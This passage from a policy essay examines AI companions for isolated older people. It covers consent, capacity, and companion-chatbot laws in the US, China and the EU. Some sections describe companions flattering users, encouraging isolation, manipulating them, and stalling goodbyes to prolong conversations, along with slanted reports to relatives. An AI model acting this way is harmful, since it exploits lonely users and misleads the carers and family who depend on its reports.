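A sensible compromise would let her choose what information the companion shares with others, with separate choices for emergencies, health and mood. She might want the care worker to know about her knee but not want her daughter to know about her nights. She should be asked again every few months.

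Dora's consent to the reports means little if refusing them means losing the companion. European data protection law doesn't treat consent as free when refusing would harm the person, and the more isolated Dora is, the more losing the companion would harm her. The town should therefore offer the companion without the reports. Astronauts face similar pressure, because the agency that wants to monitor their mood also decides who flies.

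It is harder to say who may decide for someone who can't. Dora's daughter, the town and the operator shouldn't decide alone, because each has an interest in the outcome. Her daughter receives the reports and may value her own peace of mind more than her mother's privacy. The town saves money if the device replaces visits, and the operator wants the data. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires capacity to be assessed separately for each decision. A woman with early dementia may be able to say that she doesn't want her son to hear about her nights, even if she can't follow a contract about data storage.

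One good arrangement would be for an isolated person to set out her wishes about the companion while she is well, and for an independent advocate to apply them later. If she then covers the microphone every evening, the advocate should treat that as a sign of her wishes too. She can't consent for a neighbour whose remarks the companion records when he visits.

### American companion laws

By September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists four common themes: telling users they are talking with an AI, protecting minors, responding to talk of suicide, and stopping chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. None of the four themes is the accuracy of what a companion tells relatives or carers. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii are already in effect, and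 the others take effect in 2027.

New York's first companion law, reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), covers systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. ElliQ appears to do all of these. The companion must state that it isn't human at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and again every three hours if the interaction continues. It must also detect talk of suicide or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. It doesn't have to tell anyone else, so an operator can comply even if no person learns that an isolated user is suicidal. Penalties run up to $15,000 a day.

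California's 2025 law is similar, according to AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025). It exempts voice-controlled speakers only if they neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response, so the law would probably cover a device like Dora's. From July 2027, operators must tell the state each year how often they referred users to crisis services. These reports must not contain personal information, so they can't misrepresent Dora or help her.

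The much stricter rules that both states adopted in autumn 2026 mainly protect children. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) bars operators from offering anyone under 18 features that include flattery, encouragement to keep secrets and encouragement to "self-isolate". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in October, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither New York law stops a companion from flattering an 80-year-old or encouraging her to avoid her neighbours.

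Extending the whole list to adults would be a mistake, because it also bans asking unprompted about a user's feelings and using what they said about their health more than twelve hours earlier. Dora's companion could no longer ask about her knee. The law already affects her slightly, because an operator can't just take her word that she is an adult, so she may have to pass an age check to keep those features. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum also said in Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that several of the categories are broad or undefined, which makes it hard to tell ordinary responsiveness from a violation.

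California's new law for children comes closer to the safeguards described above. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, operators will need an independent audit every two years, with the first generally due by 2029. If a child faces a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, the operator must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years, though the notice doesn't have to include them.

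### China and the European Union

China's rules on human-like AI services, which came into force on 15 July 2026 (Duball, *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*), go further for adults. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the full text, shows that operators may not cater to users so excessively that the users become dependent and their real relationships suffer. Operators also may not psychologically manipulate users into unreasonable decisions against their own interests, or make replacing human contact one of their goals. When a user asks to leave, the companion must stop without trying to prolong the conversation. That last rule would outlaw the companion's hint that it has one more thing to say, which worked so well in the experiment on goodbyes.

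The same rules prohibit content that violates "socialist core values". They therefore restrict a company's slant while requiring the state's.

The rules also require the operator to intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user clearly shows signs of suicide or another threat to life, or is suffering a major financial loss. They set no standard for the accuracy of this message and don't require the operator to show it to the user. The operator needs the user's clear consent or a legal basis for other disclosures to third parties. Users can copy and delete their conversations, but the rules have no provision for correcting them.

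Under China's rules, older users get clearer risk warnings and help with using the service. An earlier draft would have banned companions from imitating an older user's relatives, according to CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI*, but the final text has no such ban. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) argues that the rules define vulnerable groups too simply and should consider a person's mental state. For example, a severely depressed man of 45 who lives alone may need more protection than a cheerful woman of 80 with many friends.

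Enforcement of China's rules for AI companions may be weak. Where no other law applies, fines are capped at 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The authorities can also order an operator to stop providing the service, which a large company would fear much more than a fine.

The European Union has no law specifically on AI companions, but Article 5 of its AI Act has banned two relevant practices since February 2025. The first is using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision. The second is exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation to distort their behaviour. Both bans apply only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely. They would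 almost certainly cover a companion that talked Dora out of her savings, but they would not cover one that slightly favoured good news about the council. Her loneliness would count as a vulnerability under the second ban only if a court accepted it as part of her social situation.

The ban on deception also covers harm to someone other than the person deceived. If an operator used the outward report to deliberately deceive Dora's daughter into moving Dora to a nursing home, the report might break the law, but an honest mistake about washing hair would not.

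General data protection law helps more with mistakes of that kind than any of the companion laws do. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, Dora can ask for a copy of the information an operator holds about her and have errors corrected. China's personal information law and California's privacy law also give people a right to correction, though California's applies only to businesses above a certain size. Dora has to know that the report exists before she can use such a right, and if the companion is her sole mediator, her request has to go through it. A European operator normally has a month to answer, and her care worker could receive four more Friday reports in that time.
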